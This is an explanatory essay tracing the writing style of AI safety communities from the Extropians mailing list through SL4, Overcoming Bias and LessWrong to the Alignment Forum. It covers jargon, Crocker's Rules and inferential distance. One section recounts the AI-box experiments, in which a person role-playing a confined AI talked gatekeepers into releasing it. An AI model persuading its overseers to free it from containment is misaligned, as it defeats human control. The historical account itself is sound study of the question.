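# The writing style of AI safety: from transhumanist mailing lists to the Alignment Forum

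## What is the forum style of AI safety writing?

AI safety is the research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Alignment is the part of the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people actually want, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes now work on both. But much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI appeared in emails, blog essays and forum posts, and plenty of new writing still does.

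That writing has a recognisable style, which can be called "forum style". It is informal, first-person and often long, with many links and coined terms, meaning words that people in the community invented or gave a special sense. People often complain that forum style put off academic readers, the researchers, chiefly in machine learning, who work mainly through universities, conferences and journals. The complaint is hard to test because the style usually appeared alongside other things that could have put them off. A professor who gave up on a blog essay about superintelligence in 2008 may have disliked the prose, the subject, the blog format or the author's lack of a university post. So it helps to define the style by features a reader can point to in a text, without including the ideas.

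### The five venues

The oldest of the five venues, the Extropians' mailing list, came out of transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and the ceiling on intelligence. The Extropians were a branch of the movement that had a strong libertarian streak at first, and they took their name from "extropy", a word made up as the opposite of entropy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, recalled that many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist views on the list.

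| Venue | Began | Founders | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | 1991 | Perry Metzger, within the circle around Max More's Extropy Institute | Email discussion list |
| SL4 | February 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Moderated email list |
| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | Robin Hanson, with Yudkowsky as the other main author | Group blog with comments |
| LessWrong | February 2009 | Yudkowsky | Community blog and forum with threaded comments and votes |
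| Alignment Forum | October 2018 | Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, of the LessWrong team | Forum where only approved members post directly |

Metzger is credited with starting the list because of an offhand remark. A subscriber told a story about him in *Diminishing degrees of separation*, a message to the list. More (2001) replied in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that Metzger had started it, and pointed to 1991 in the institute's history. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* gives the same year. The Alignment Forum officially launched in October 2018, and a test version was announced on 10 July, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

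The venues shared people as well as interests. SL4 split off from the Extropians list so that its members could talk coherently about the most startling future technologies, according to one participant's account in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. Bostrom names four thoughtful regulars of the 1990s scene. Three of them (Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney) are on an early list of Overcoming Bias contributors that Issa Rice records in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, as are Bostrom and Yudkowsky. LessWrong then started with Yudkowsky's old blog posts and drew some of its first users from SL4, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*. With this much overlap, writing habits could pass from one site to the next without anyone deliberately teaching them.

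### How a machine learning paper reaches its readers

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, publish mainly at conferences. When they finish a paper they often put it on arXiv, a free online server, straight away. At that point it is a preprint: anyone can read it and cite it, and no expert has had to approve its findings. (The server's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research. They do not check whether it is right.)

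The authors also submit the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML for peer review. The organisers send it, usually with the authors' names removed, to several researchers in the same area, who anonymously write criticisms and give scores. The authors reply, and a more senior reviewer weighs the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection, typically some months after submission. If the paper is accepted, the authors present it as a poster or a talk, and it appears in the published proceedings. If it is rejected, they tend to revise it and try the next conference.

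The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) lists immediate publication first among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences. A preprint is nearly as immediate, so speed is a smaller difference between forum posts and academic papers than it looks. They differ more in what happens to the text before and after it is posted, and in what the writer expects readers to put up with.

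### Seven features to look for

| Feature | Forum-style post | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | "I", contractions, jokes, the author's own doubts | "We", and next to nothing about the author |
| Length and shape | Any length, any order, often one part of a series | Roughly eight to ten pages of main text in a familiar order, then appendices |
| Vocabulary | Coined terms, with a link in place of a definition | Terms with a definition in the text or a citation |
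| Argument | Thought experiments, imagined futures, now and then fiction | Experiments, proofs, comparisons with earlier methods |
| Confidence | The author's own estimate, in words or as a probability | Error bars, statistical tests, a section on limitations |
| References | Links, mostly to other posts | A long list, mostly of academic work |
| Scrutiny | Votes and public comments after publication | Anonymous reviewers before acceptance |

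The easiest feature of forum style to spot is its informal voice. A 2026 LessWrong post, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, begins: "Claude & I vibecoded an interface for the extropians mailing list." (Claude is an AI model from Anthropic, and to vibecode is to have such a model write software from loose instructions.) The participant who remembered the founding of SL4 introduces its founder as "This guy Eli-something-or-other". A conference paper would call the interface a searchable archive and give the founder's full name.

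Writers at these venues had no page limit. The editors of Overcoming Bias limited comments to 500 words, more than twice the length of many conference abstracts, and the site's *About* page pointed anyone who needed more space to a monthly open thread. Authors with a bigger subject wrote a "sequence", a series of linked posts. When the Alignment Forum opened, its developers planned to release about one post a day from its introductory sequences for six to eight weeks.

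A writer who has already explained an idea in an earlier post can link to it and use a coined term in place of several paragraphs of explanation. This suits readers who know the earlier post, but others have to follow the link, possibly to a page with its own links. The developers of the AI Alignment Forum complained in their launch FAQ that existing places for discussion had "unclear assumptions about what's common knowledge", and Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, named easier entry for new people as a core design goal. Their remedy was to provide better introductions, not to ask members to write differently.

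Academics, especially philosophers, also use thought experiments. The best known in AI safety is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The story supports the conceptual point that great intelligence does not guarantee decent goals, but it contains no data. That would be acceptable in a philosophy journal, but a machine learning reviewer, who expects a result to compare with other results, might not know how to assess it. Fiction is rarer than thought experiments and less like academic writing. Yudkowsky's long serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which ran from 2010 to 2015, teaches lessons about reasoning through a Harry who thinks like a scientist. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through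 it.

Forum authors often open with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and how much work lies behind the post. An author might write that the post took an afternoon and that they would bet on its main claim at two to one. Even the Forum's launch FAQ included a forecast of 3.2 comments and 0.99 posts per day, which the developers made by asking 34 early users to predict how much they would write and adding up the answers. They promised, with a winking face, to check everyone's accuracy in a year. Conference authors report how much a score would vary if they ran the experiment again, but they rarely put a number on their own belief in the paper's broader claim.

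The references in the 2021 FAQ are fairly typical of the forum style. The FAQ recommends four introductions to alignment research, all of them sequences of forum posts, whereas a graduate course in machine learning would assign a list of papers.

The same team called readers' rating of posts a distributed form of "peer review", and the 2018 developers had gone further, expecting a forum to review work faster and more comprehensively than a journal or conference could. A forum can easily be faster, but how comprehensively it reviews a post depends on who chooses to respond. A conference reviewer has agreed to read the whole paper and must comment on it even if it doesn't interest them, whereas a forum reader can vote after two paragraphs, and a post that interests nobody may get no criticism. The Forum does screen submissions from non-members, but only to decide whether a post belongs on the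 site. Some alignment researchers evidently want journal review as well. *An Alignment Journal* describes a planned journal whose organisers intend to give editorial authority to a board of respected researchers.

Of the seven features, only scrutiny belongs to the website rather than the prose. A post moved unchanged from the Forum to arXiv keeps its "I", links and thought experiments but loses its votes and comment thread. Comparing readers' reactions to the two versions therefore shows an effect of venue. Learning anything about style requires a rewritten version.

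Plenty of forum posts have only a few of these features. Some are researchers' summaries of their own conference papers, with graphs and a formal reference list. Others are mostly mathematics, which the Forum's text editor supports through LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting equations. In the developers' survey, early users wanted new research slightly more than informal discussion. The survey asked the same 34 people to imagine seeing one post a day and to say how often they would want each kind, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and assumptions 4.1. Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI averaged 3.3, and general forecasting of when such AI might arrive averaged 2.2. These answers came from a small invited group and show what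 readers hoped for, which may differ from what writers then posted. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a post is in forum style because it appeared on the Alignment Forum. Conference papers can also resemble forum posts, since some machine learning conferences now accept position papers, which argue for a view and may report no experiment.

### One passage in plain words

An undated reader comment below the list of four introductions in the 2021 FAQ shows how much a forum writer can leave out. The commenter thinks the list has aged badly: "There's nothing on interpretability, Paul's work now extends far beyond IDA, etc."

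The sentence is twelve words long, and an outsider would have to look up three of them.

- *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. (A neural network is the kind of program behind current AI systems, which learns from examples.)
- *Paul* is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The commenter expects a first name to be enough.
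- *IDA* is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. A person first answers difficult questions with the help of several copies of a weak AI assistant, which is the amplification. Developers then train a new model to produce the same answers on its own, which is the distillation. The new model takes over as the assistant, and the cycle starts again.

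Even a diligent newcomer could get stuck on the last one. The reading list lists Christiano's sequence as "Iterated Amplification", so searching the FAQ for "IDA" returns only the comment.

In plain words, the commenter is saying: "The recommended reading leaves out the research that looks inside AI systems to explain their behaviour. It also covers only one early proposal by Paul Christiano, who has worked on many other things since." This version is nearly three times as long as the original comment, and a forum regular would learn nothing from the extra words.

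The thread also contains a small example of commenters acting as reviewers. Another reader had already reported working through the list in late 2021, taking its order literally and starting with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*, a sequence on how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts in. The reader found it a confusing introduction but later came to appreciate it. Someone from the site agreed that the list needed work and offered to lightly edit and use any replacement paragraph a reader sent, but the four sequences stayed where they were.

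## What did the 1990s transhumanist mailing lists pass on?

Subscribers to the Extropians list sent emails to one address, and software forwarded them to everybody else without an editor reading them first. Replies went out the same way, often within the hour. Another program turned the messages into web pages that readers could sort by author, date, subject or thread, so people could still read an argument after it had ended.

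Subscribers to the extropians mailing list had a lot to read. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. *Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages.

Some messages read like essays. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks arguing about the "singularity", the idea that superhuman intelligence would change the world beyond anything people can now predict. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea, joined in. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption, opened with an article he had already posted in July. That month Yudkowsky also wrote *Singularity: Horizon*, in which he said that he doubted anything would be left of our world, and that he was only posting "to try and clear up some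 terminology". The economist Robin Hanson put 15 posts from the debate on his university web page, with authors and dates, like papers from a workshop.

### Nine hours of argument about rudeness

The exchanges of 28 September 1999 about Crocker's Rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer on the list, show how a typical argument ran. In *Crocker's Rules*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the rules as a promise to let other people say anything to you and to accept that "if I take offense, it's my fault". He expected two people under the rules to exchange ideas in the minimum time, hoped they would drive out "manners", and declared that he was operating under them himself.

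Finney answered 54 minutes later. He thought the rules would cause constant friction with the rest of the world, and that most people who adopted them would still get hurt and hide it. He preferred a maxim from the design of computer networks, "be conservative in what you send and be liberal in what you accept". Within another hour Crocker replied that he tried to do exactly this in practice. He agreed that politeness had evolved for good reasons, but said that pain had too.

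By early evening Yudkowsky had cut Finney's message into six pieces and answered each one beneath it. Email programs made this easy by putting an angle bracket in front of every quoted line. He repeatedly made the correction that the rules cover what a person reads, not what they write, and he conceded that nobody should adopt them under peer pressure. The format shows exactly which sentence each answer is about, but it also makes omissions hard to notice. Finney had argued that people grow out of bluntness as they mature, and that societies developed politeness over many generations so that very different people could get along. Yudkowsky quoted neither paragraph, so a subscriber who read only his reply would not have known about either argument.

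SL4 later had its own page on the rules. Histre's *Crocker's Rules*, a reader's saved extracts from that page, describes the rules as "a discipline, not a privilege". Declaring them doesn't entitle a person to insult others or to expect the same openness in return.

### Light moderation and new names

The Extropians applied their own philosophy to running their mailing list. One of the values they listed for "Extropia", their ideal community, was spontaneous order, the idea that people can arrange their affairs without anyone directing them. In November 2001 a subscriber complained that the list's owners were letting personal attacks ruin the Extropy Institute's reputation. E. Shaun Russell (2001), the list's administrator, replied in *List Rules Part 1* that he would rather not enforce anything, because "a spontaneous order of sorts has always sorted things out". The one recent exception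 he named was a 1999 moratorium on discussing guns.

The institute had tried a firmer measure a year earlier, in November 2000, when Max More announced that newcomers would need approval, as a stopgap against people who joined to cause trouble. Yudkowsky predicted that this would kill the list, which he thought was mainly useful as a meeting point for futurists. He wanted moderators who were less reluctant to use their powers. He had vetted applicants to his own list since April 1999, so he did not object to screening in general.

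Many Extropians also chose new names. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that Max More was born Max O'Connor, and listed Mark Plus and Simon! D Levy among other notable members. *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the movement, adds MP-Infinity and Skye D'Aureous. These names served more to express an outlook than to hide anyone's identity. The heaviest contributors to the arguments above (Finney, Hanson, Crocker and Yudkowsky) all signed with their real names.

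### Words with their inventors attached

More (2001) posted a revised glossary of Extropian terms on 23 December, most of which had first appeared in the movement's magazine, *Extropy*. The glossary includes "hubris", the collective noun for Extropians. Many entries end with a name and a date in square brackets, like a citation. These credit David Krieger with "disasterbation" (1993), idly fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them, and Russell Whitaker with "smart-faced" (1991), the condition people reach by taking cognition-enhancing drugs together.

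Quite a few of the words express a judgment. "Deathism" is the set of attitudes that accepts or glorifies death, a "neg" is someone who habitually complains, and a "rif" is a supporter of Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering. People who use these words assume their conclusion instead of arguing for it. Other entries came from outside, including "meme" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, "adhocracy" from the futurist Alvin Toffler, and "singularity" from Vinge.

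Although More had removed several terms that never caught on, a subscriber who signed as Jacques objected to two that More included. One was "extranet", which More had defined a month earlier as the whole emerging network of computers, phones and embedded chips. Jacques pointed out that the word was already commonly used for a private network run over the internet. He also wanted to drop "hypertext", because it had become ordinary English.

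Less than an hour and a half after More's message, Yudkowsky sent in a batch of his own, partly copied from the glossaries of his web essays. These were mostly about AI:

- *Seed AI* is an AI designed to improve itself repeatedly, so that its makers need only reach a modest level of intelligence and the program does the rest.
- A *hard takeoff* is a singularity that happens within hours or weeks instead of months or decades.
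- *Friendly AI* is, "broadly speaking, one of the good guys", with a longer definition about acting within humanity's moral frame of reference.

He had left the web formatting in, so the email has markup around words that had their own entries, like "nanocomputer" in the definition of "computronium" (matter turned into the most efficient possible computer). This is an early form of the forum habit of linking coined terms.

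### Shock levels and the door policy of SL4

Yudkowsky's 1999 scale of future shock levels sorted people by the technologies they could contemplate calmly. People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday gadgets. Level 1 covers technologies that *Wired* magazine might report on, such as virtual reality. Level 2, the level of the average science fiction fan, includes medical immortality and travel between planets. Level 3, the level of transhumanists, includes nanotechnology, human-level AI and copying minds into computers. Level 4 covers superintelligence and the end of life as we know it.

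The scale came with advice not to introduce someone to an idea more than one level above their own. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, drew a similar lesson in a notice titled *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. It said that careful wording can move people up the scale and that level 4 ideas could be phrased to suit newcomers better. The scale could therefore have served as a guide to plain writing, but Yudkowsky used it to name a mailing list for people who were already comfortable with such ideas.

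That list had a stricter forerunner for people working to bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky described the new list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (April 1999) and called the Extropians list its parent. He reported three common complaints about the Extropians list: too little practical discussion, nobody with the resources to act, and too many poor posts. Applicants he didn't know could send their intended first post or a reason why he should be begging them to join. He would remove members who could not spell, reason or stay on topic, with a "gentle referral to the Extropian mailing list". Philosophy and ethics were mostly off limits, a policy the later forums did not copy.

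He also told members to spend a few minutes polishing each post to save everyone else the effort of reading a bad one. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) defended the spelling rule partly as a way to save readers effort, but said it was mainly an "easy cluefulness metric". In the same message, he explained why the list did not want readers who were merely curious. He wrote that one "differential" was outweighed by another, and introduced the sentence with "let's see if I can express this in English".

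SL4 followed within a year. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's own history puts the list's creation "around 2001", but the archive contains messages from 2000. The list began on OneList, a free commercial service that added credit card advertisements to messages. In *washington post article*, a thread from that spring, a subscriber forwarded a newspaper report in which Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies might wipe out humanity. Three weeks later the chief executive of a small software company replied that he had an answer, which involved his company's technology. He typed his reply above the full text of the article instead of responding line by line.

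Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a usual preference for advanced subjects over "rehashing the basics". According to SL4's chat page, the chat room, unlike the mailing list, was "sometimes newbie-friendly. (Sometimes.)"

In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that people were already using the shock levels to describe what fascinated someone, when he had meant what no longer shocked that person. By his definition, New Age believers scored about minus 3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". But he accepted that the audience decided how the terms were used, and said he should probably revise the document someday.

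### Essays with version numbers

Alongside the emails, Yudkowsky published long essays on his own web pages. He wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. It opens with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and suppose the researchers are now AIs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

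2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The formula gives infinite speed after four years. Yudkowsky knew that physical limits would stop the process well before that, but his point was that it might go very far first. The essay went online without review. A reviewer would probably have asked why progress in hardware should depend only on how fast the designers think, when faster thinking doesn't speed up factories or experiments.

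He released these works the way programmers release software. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, and "rushed out" version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* that May, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had reached version 1.0.10 when he added a note that much of it was obsolete. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) came in a compact edition and an extended edition that commented on the compact one.

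"Creating Friendly AI" (2001) was the longest of them, well over 200 pages when later typeset. It was published by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded the year before. Its subject is how to build an AI whose goals stay good while it rewrites itself. One of its proposals, called "external reference semantics", is that the AI should treat what its programmers say about its goals as evidence of what they were trying to describe, not as the final definition. The AI then has a reason to accept corrections to a badly phrased goal, because a better description would bring it closer to what the programmers meant. Alignment researchers still work on versions of this problem. But the text used a private vocabulary and reported no experiments, and only colleagues and interested list members scrutinized it.

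### Ten dollars to keep the AI in

SL4's best-known episode began with a proposal to keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer and let it only exchange text with its makers. Members were debating this by June 2001, in a thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". Yudkowsky started testing it on volunteers in 2002.

Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians about the experiments in a July email, *AI-Box Experiments*. It opens with an imaginary conversation in which one person is certain that no AI could talk them into letting it out. The other offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, with ten dollars for the first person if they don't let it out. The email then lists two real experiments, one with Nathan Russell and one with David McFadzean, and links to seven messages about them from March and July in the SL4 archive. It ends with a link to a suggested protocol for running more.

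Both men let Yudkowsky out. Neither side published the conversation, and he has always refused to say how he did it. This secrecy was strange on a list where almost everything else remained public, and it annoyed many people, some of whom suspected a fake. Justin Corwin, another SL4 member, later ran his own experiments and did post a partial transcript.

The imaginary sceptic says there is "no chance" of being persuaded, and one failure by somebody equally confident is enough to make that certainty look unwise. But the results are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Two volunteers from a small circle, with ten dollars at stake, are a tiny and unusual sample, and Yudkowsky later reported losing two of three further attempts for higher stakes. A psychology journal would have wanted the transcripts and many more subjects. On SL4, a dramatic demonstration, a public result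 and an invitation for readers to try it themselves were enough to keep people arguing for years.

### Inheritance or ordinary internet manners?

*A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the EA Forum, credits the group with influencing much of today's online intellectual culture, especially effective altruism and the community around LessWrong. The overlap of people makes that plausible. But the same people also used Usenet, the worldwide system of discussion groups that predates the web, and many had grown up with hacker slang and science fiction fandom, so writing habits found on both the lists and the Alignment Forum may have come from elsewhere.

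| Habit on the lists | Link to the later forums | Common elsewhere at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting and answering line by line | Shared members only | Yes, on Usenet and ordinary email lists |
| Pseudonyms | Shared members only | Yes, across the internet |
| Coined words with glossaries | Yudkowsky brought his AI terms with him | Yes, among hackers and Cypherpunks |
| Inviting others to be blunt | The Alignment Forum's wiki has an entry close to SL4's wording | Bluntness was, the formal invitation was not |
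| Ranking people by shock level | A LessWrong post still discusses the scale | No |
| Long essays published without review | Same author, and LessWrong's history supplies a motive | Yes, on personal web pages |

Line-by-line quotation is the weakest example of something the transhumanist lists passed on, because other online groups had similar habits. John Duncan's Usenet message *Re: Partners Wanted* (July 1999) has quotations nested inside quotations, below a reply as curt as anything on the Extropians list: "Please take this to alt.flame. Now." In *Liblicense-l: rules of the road* (2008), the moderator of a librarians' list about licences for electronic journals had to ask subscribers to stop attaching sixteen earlier messages to a one-line agreement.

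Glossaries were common too. Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer on hacker culture, maintains the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, according to his Cato Unbound profile. In December 1993 somebody sent the Cypherpunks, a list for enthusiasts of encryption and privacy, *The Cyber Lexicon of 2030 AD*, a dictionary of invented words from an imagined future. One is "autolott", a lottery that enters people automatically whenever money changes hands. The Cypherpunks are not an independent comparison, since Finney and others belonged to both groups. The hackers are a better one because their networks were older. Raymond's *The Early Hackers* says mailing lists on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, pioneered a style of communication, and the best known of the social lists was for science fiction fans.

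Raymond is also the nearest thing to a control case. About 20 years older than Yudkowsky, he came to similar ideas without the Extropians. Raymond, in *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021), recalls reading Yudkowsky's early essay on the virtues of rationality and finding it full of allusions to books he already knew. He traces the approach to analytic philosophy, Zen, science fiction and General Semantics, a 1930s programme for clearer thinking that supplied the slogan "The map is not the territory". Yudkowsky confirmed much of this to him by email. One shared influence is Robert Heinlein's story "Gulf" (1949), in which a secret group of unusually rational people invents a language for faster and more precise thought. A teenager who loved that story would hardly need a mailing list to make coined words attractive. (Yudkowsky's acknowledged reading also includes George Orwell's "Politics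 and the English Language", which tells writers to avoid jargon if they can think of an everyday equivalent.)

Crocker's Rules have the clearest link to the mailing lists. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Crocker's Rules*, says that declaring the rules means accepting "full responsibility for the operation of your own mind", and the same words appeared on SL4's page. But the text also spread well beyond AI safety. HorlogeSkynet (2018) copied it onto a site for programmers in *Simple GitHub Gist for the Crocker's Rules*, and a week later free software developers were quoting it at one another on LWN (2018), a Linux news site. The evidence for shock levels is weaker and comes from LessWrong posts like *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*.

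The lists also gave Yudkowsky a reason to write differently. According to LessWrong's history, he grew frustrated on SL4 with people who he thought could not reason properly, failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), and eventually decided to teach rationality first and return to AI later. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* claims that an exasperating exchange with its author provoked Yudkowsky to write a guide to the theorem. He later taught rationality on a much larger scale in the Sequences, a series of blog essays.

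So the informal voice, the quoting and the taste for slang would probably have reached LessWrong anyway, through almost any group of programmers who read science fiction. The lists themselves contributed a formal way to invite bluntness, much of the early vocabulary for superintelligence, and an author who had given up on correcting people one email at a time.

### Gaps in the archive

The surviving record is incomplete and partly unreliable. The 130,000 messages cover about eight years of a list that began in 1991 and was still running in 2002, so whole years are missing. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* noted a further gap of about a year and a half before the archive of the successor list begins. Adding that archive brought the total to 256,000 messages. Most links in the emails no longer work, which makes it harder to follow writers who linked to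 an explanation instead of writing it out. Some senders' clocks were also wrong, and the index for August 2000 includes dates from July 1996 to February 2036.

SL4's archive survived somewhat better. It moved from one of Yudkowsky's domains to the list's own, and a copy made in July 2013 is still available on a site run by Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer who had belonged to both lists. The seven links in the AI-box announcement point to Yudkowsky's domain, so a reader may have to look up the messages in Dai's copy. Long quotations in replies were a nuisance at the time but now serve as backups. For example, the executive who answered the extinction warning in April 2000 left the whole earlier message below his reply, including a newspaper article and a credit card advertisement.

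## How did Overcoming Bias and LessWrong build a shared vocabulary?

An email to SL4 was usually a reply in the middle of an argument, and it made little sense to anyone who had missed the earlier messages. Subscribers could link to old messages in the archive, but few people wrote with later readers in mind. A post on Overcoming Bias had its own title and page, with arguments about it in the comments. Yudkowsky could now explain an idea once and link everyone to that post.

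For most of 2007 and 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted almost every day, generally covering one idea per essay and naming it in the title. Between 22 and 25 October 2007 he published at least four essays, three of them about why explanations fail. Later essays linked to earlier ones instead of repeating them. He wrote some of them for readers who had read the previous day's essay. One from February 2008 continues an earlier argument with the words "Yesterday we saw".

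These essays are known as the Sequences. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published an edited selection of them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which has more than 300 essays and roughly 600,000 words.

### Yudkowsky's case for explaining every step

Yudkowsky argued for this much explanation in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which he published on 22 October 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a later discussion thread. Inferential distance is the number of steps of background a reader still needs before an argument makes sense.

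His explanation starts with hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing. Somebody who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they might want to drink from it. People hardly ever had to explain two new concepts at once. He argues that humans therefore evolved to expect short distances. A speaker whose claim has no obvious support sounds like a liar or an idiot, and a listener who can't see something obvious seems stupid or stubborn.

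His example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". That works on a physicist, who has learned to respect simple theories from the history of science between Newton and Einstein. Other people hear a mildly interesting point from someone too attached to their own idea. The biologist then decides that non-scientists are hopeless, when in fact the explanation started only one step back and the audience needed it to start at least two steps back.

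Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from what the audience already accepts and explain each step from there. "If you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself", he writes, using a programmer's term for going back repeatedly. He also warns against hinting that you know things the audience doesn't, because they will find you condescending.

Yudkowsky's advice doesn't depend on the oasis story. He gives no anthropological evidence for it, and a real band might well have had a healer or a tracker who knew things the others did not. But economists and psychologists had already found in experiments that people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it, a closely related problem they called the "curse of knowledge".

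By this reasoning, a long series of essays helps newcomers, provided they read it, because each essay supplies a step they lack. The idea can also be used to excuse weak arguments. Some LessWrong readers took it to mean that a person who notices a gap in an expert's argument should first suspect their own ignorance, although Yudkowsky's essay puts the burden mainly on the person explaining. Suspecting one's own ignorance first is sensible for a physics student, whose textbook has survived decades of checking, but much riskier with a new argument about superintelligence, where the gap may be real.

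### What a newcomer has to read

"Inferential distance" is itself a coined term, and a fairly easy one. *Inferential Distance*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Alexander, Bloom and colleagues, defines it in one sentence and refers readers to the 2007 essay. LessWrong's entry of the same name has the same text.

In the essay, a newcomer meets two more named ideas, each with its own essay. Yudkowsky explains self-anchoring in a parenthesis as modelling other minds as slightly altered versions of your own. He doesn't explain the illusion of transparency there, which is the feeling that your meaning must be clear to others because it is clear to you. The essay on that illusion starts from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was easy to predict, which also has its own essay. A newcomer therefore has to read four essays to understand one term properly, or five to also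 learn why biologists care so much about simplicity.

Four short essays take perhaps 20 minutes to read, and most people can manage with the definition. Yudkowsky ended his essay by joking that he had "some sad news" for anyone who thought they could explain the concept in a few words. The wiki quotes this joke after giving a short definition.

Such terms are harder to follow when many appear together. By the end of 2008, at least 17 more posts on the blog had linked to the inferential distance essay, including posts on quantum physics, personal identity, morality and AI, and these posts had many other links. Two of them, *Fake Utility Functions* and *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, are dated 6 December 2007. A regular reader could guess that the second title played on the first, but a newcomer couldn't tell what either post was about.

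Insiders found the term useful. In a comment on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, one reader said they had been only vaguely aware of the problem before they got a distinct concept for it from the essay. They now used the idea in nearly every conversation and tried to explain it to others more often than anything else from Overcoming Bias. People still link to the essay, including in a 2025 post about briefing more than 70 lawmakers on the dangers of AI and an April 2026 post on why it is so hard to convince people of effective altruism.

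### Doing without the word

*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published four months after his essay on inferential distance, gives advice that leads away from using coined terms. The name comes from a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or closely related words. Yudkowsky's description of baseball begins with "an artificial group conflict" and goes on to mention a long wooden cylinder.

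The serious use is in arguments. Suppose Albert believes that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry believes that it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert has to talk about vibrations in the air and Barry about somebody's experience of hearing, and they find that they don't disagree. The method can also reveal a disagreement between people who use the same words. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within 30 years and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence" or words like "think" and "computers", they might find that they expected quite different futures.

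He prefers this to defining terms, which he thinks most philosophers would advise. *Taboo Your Words* also warns people not to "invent a new word to use instead". This advice is odd, because he was putting a new name in an essay title nearly every day. The two habits can fit together if writers use a name only when everybody in the conversation already understands the idea, and drop it as soon as somebody seems to mean something else. But a blogger can't see when readers are puzzled, so in practice the name usually stays.

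The technique soon became known as "rationalist taboo". LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* notes that mainstream philosophers have a similar procedure called "unpacking". A 2012 post, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, was about a term that Yudkowsky had sent to the Extropians for their glossary. Regulars would have understood the title as a request to stop using the phrase and describe what the AI would do, though an outsider would probably read it as a call to ban the subject.

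An ordinary word with a private meaning can be worse than a strange term like "mesa-optimizer", because readers don't realize they need to look it up. A 2016 post, *The Pink Sparkly Ball Thing*, recommended "unique, non-obvious terms for nuanced concepts", which is close to the opposite of tabooing.

Members of the community never settled on one policy about jargon. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a 2023 list of norms, asks for simple, concrete, literal and precise language. It also tells people to practise "rationalist taboo", a coined term that newcomers have to learn before they can follow the advice. Some members also noticed that tabooing a word can be unfair, because being unable to explain the colour red without using the word doesn't prove that there is nothing to explain.

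### Hanson's shorter posts

Robin Hanson, by contrast, typically used his posts on the same blog to offer an economist's explanation of a research finding or a puzzling habit in a few paragraphs. He often argued that people were showing off to each other instead of pursuing their stated goals. *Politics isn't about Policy* (2008) opens with a list of such claims, including that school isn't about learning and medicine isn't about health. A reader could disagree with that post without having read anything else by Hanson.

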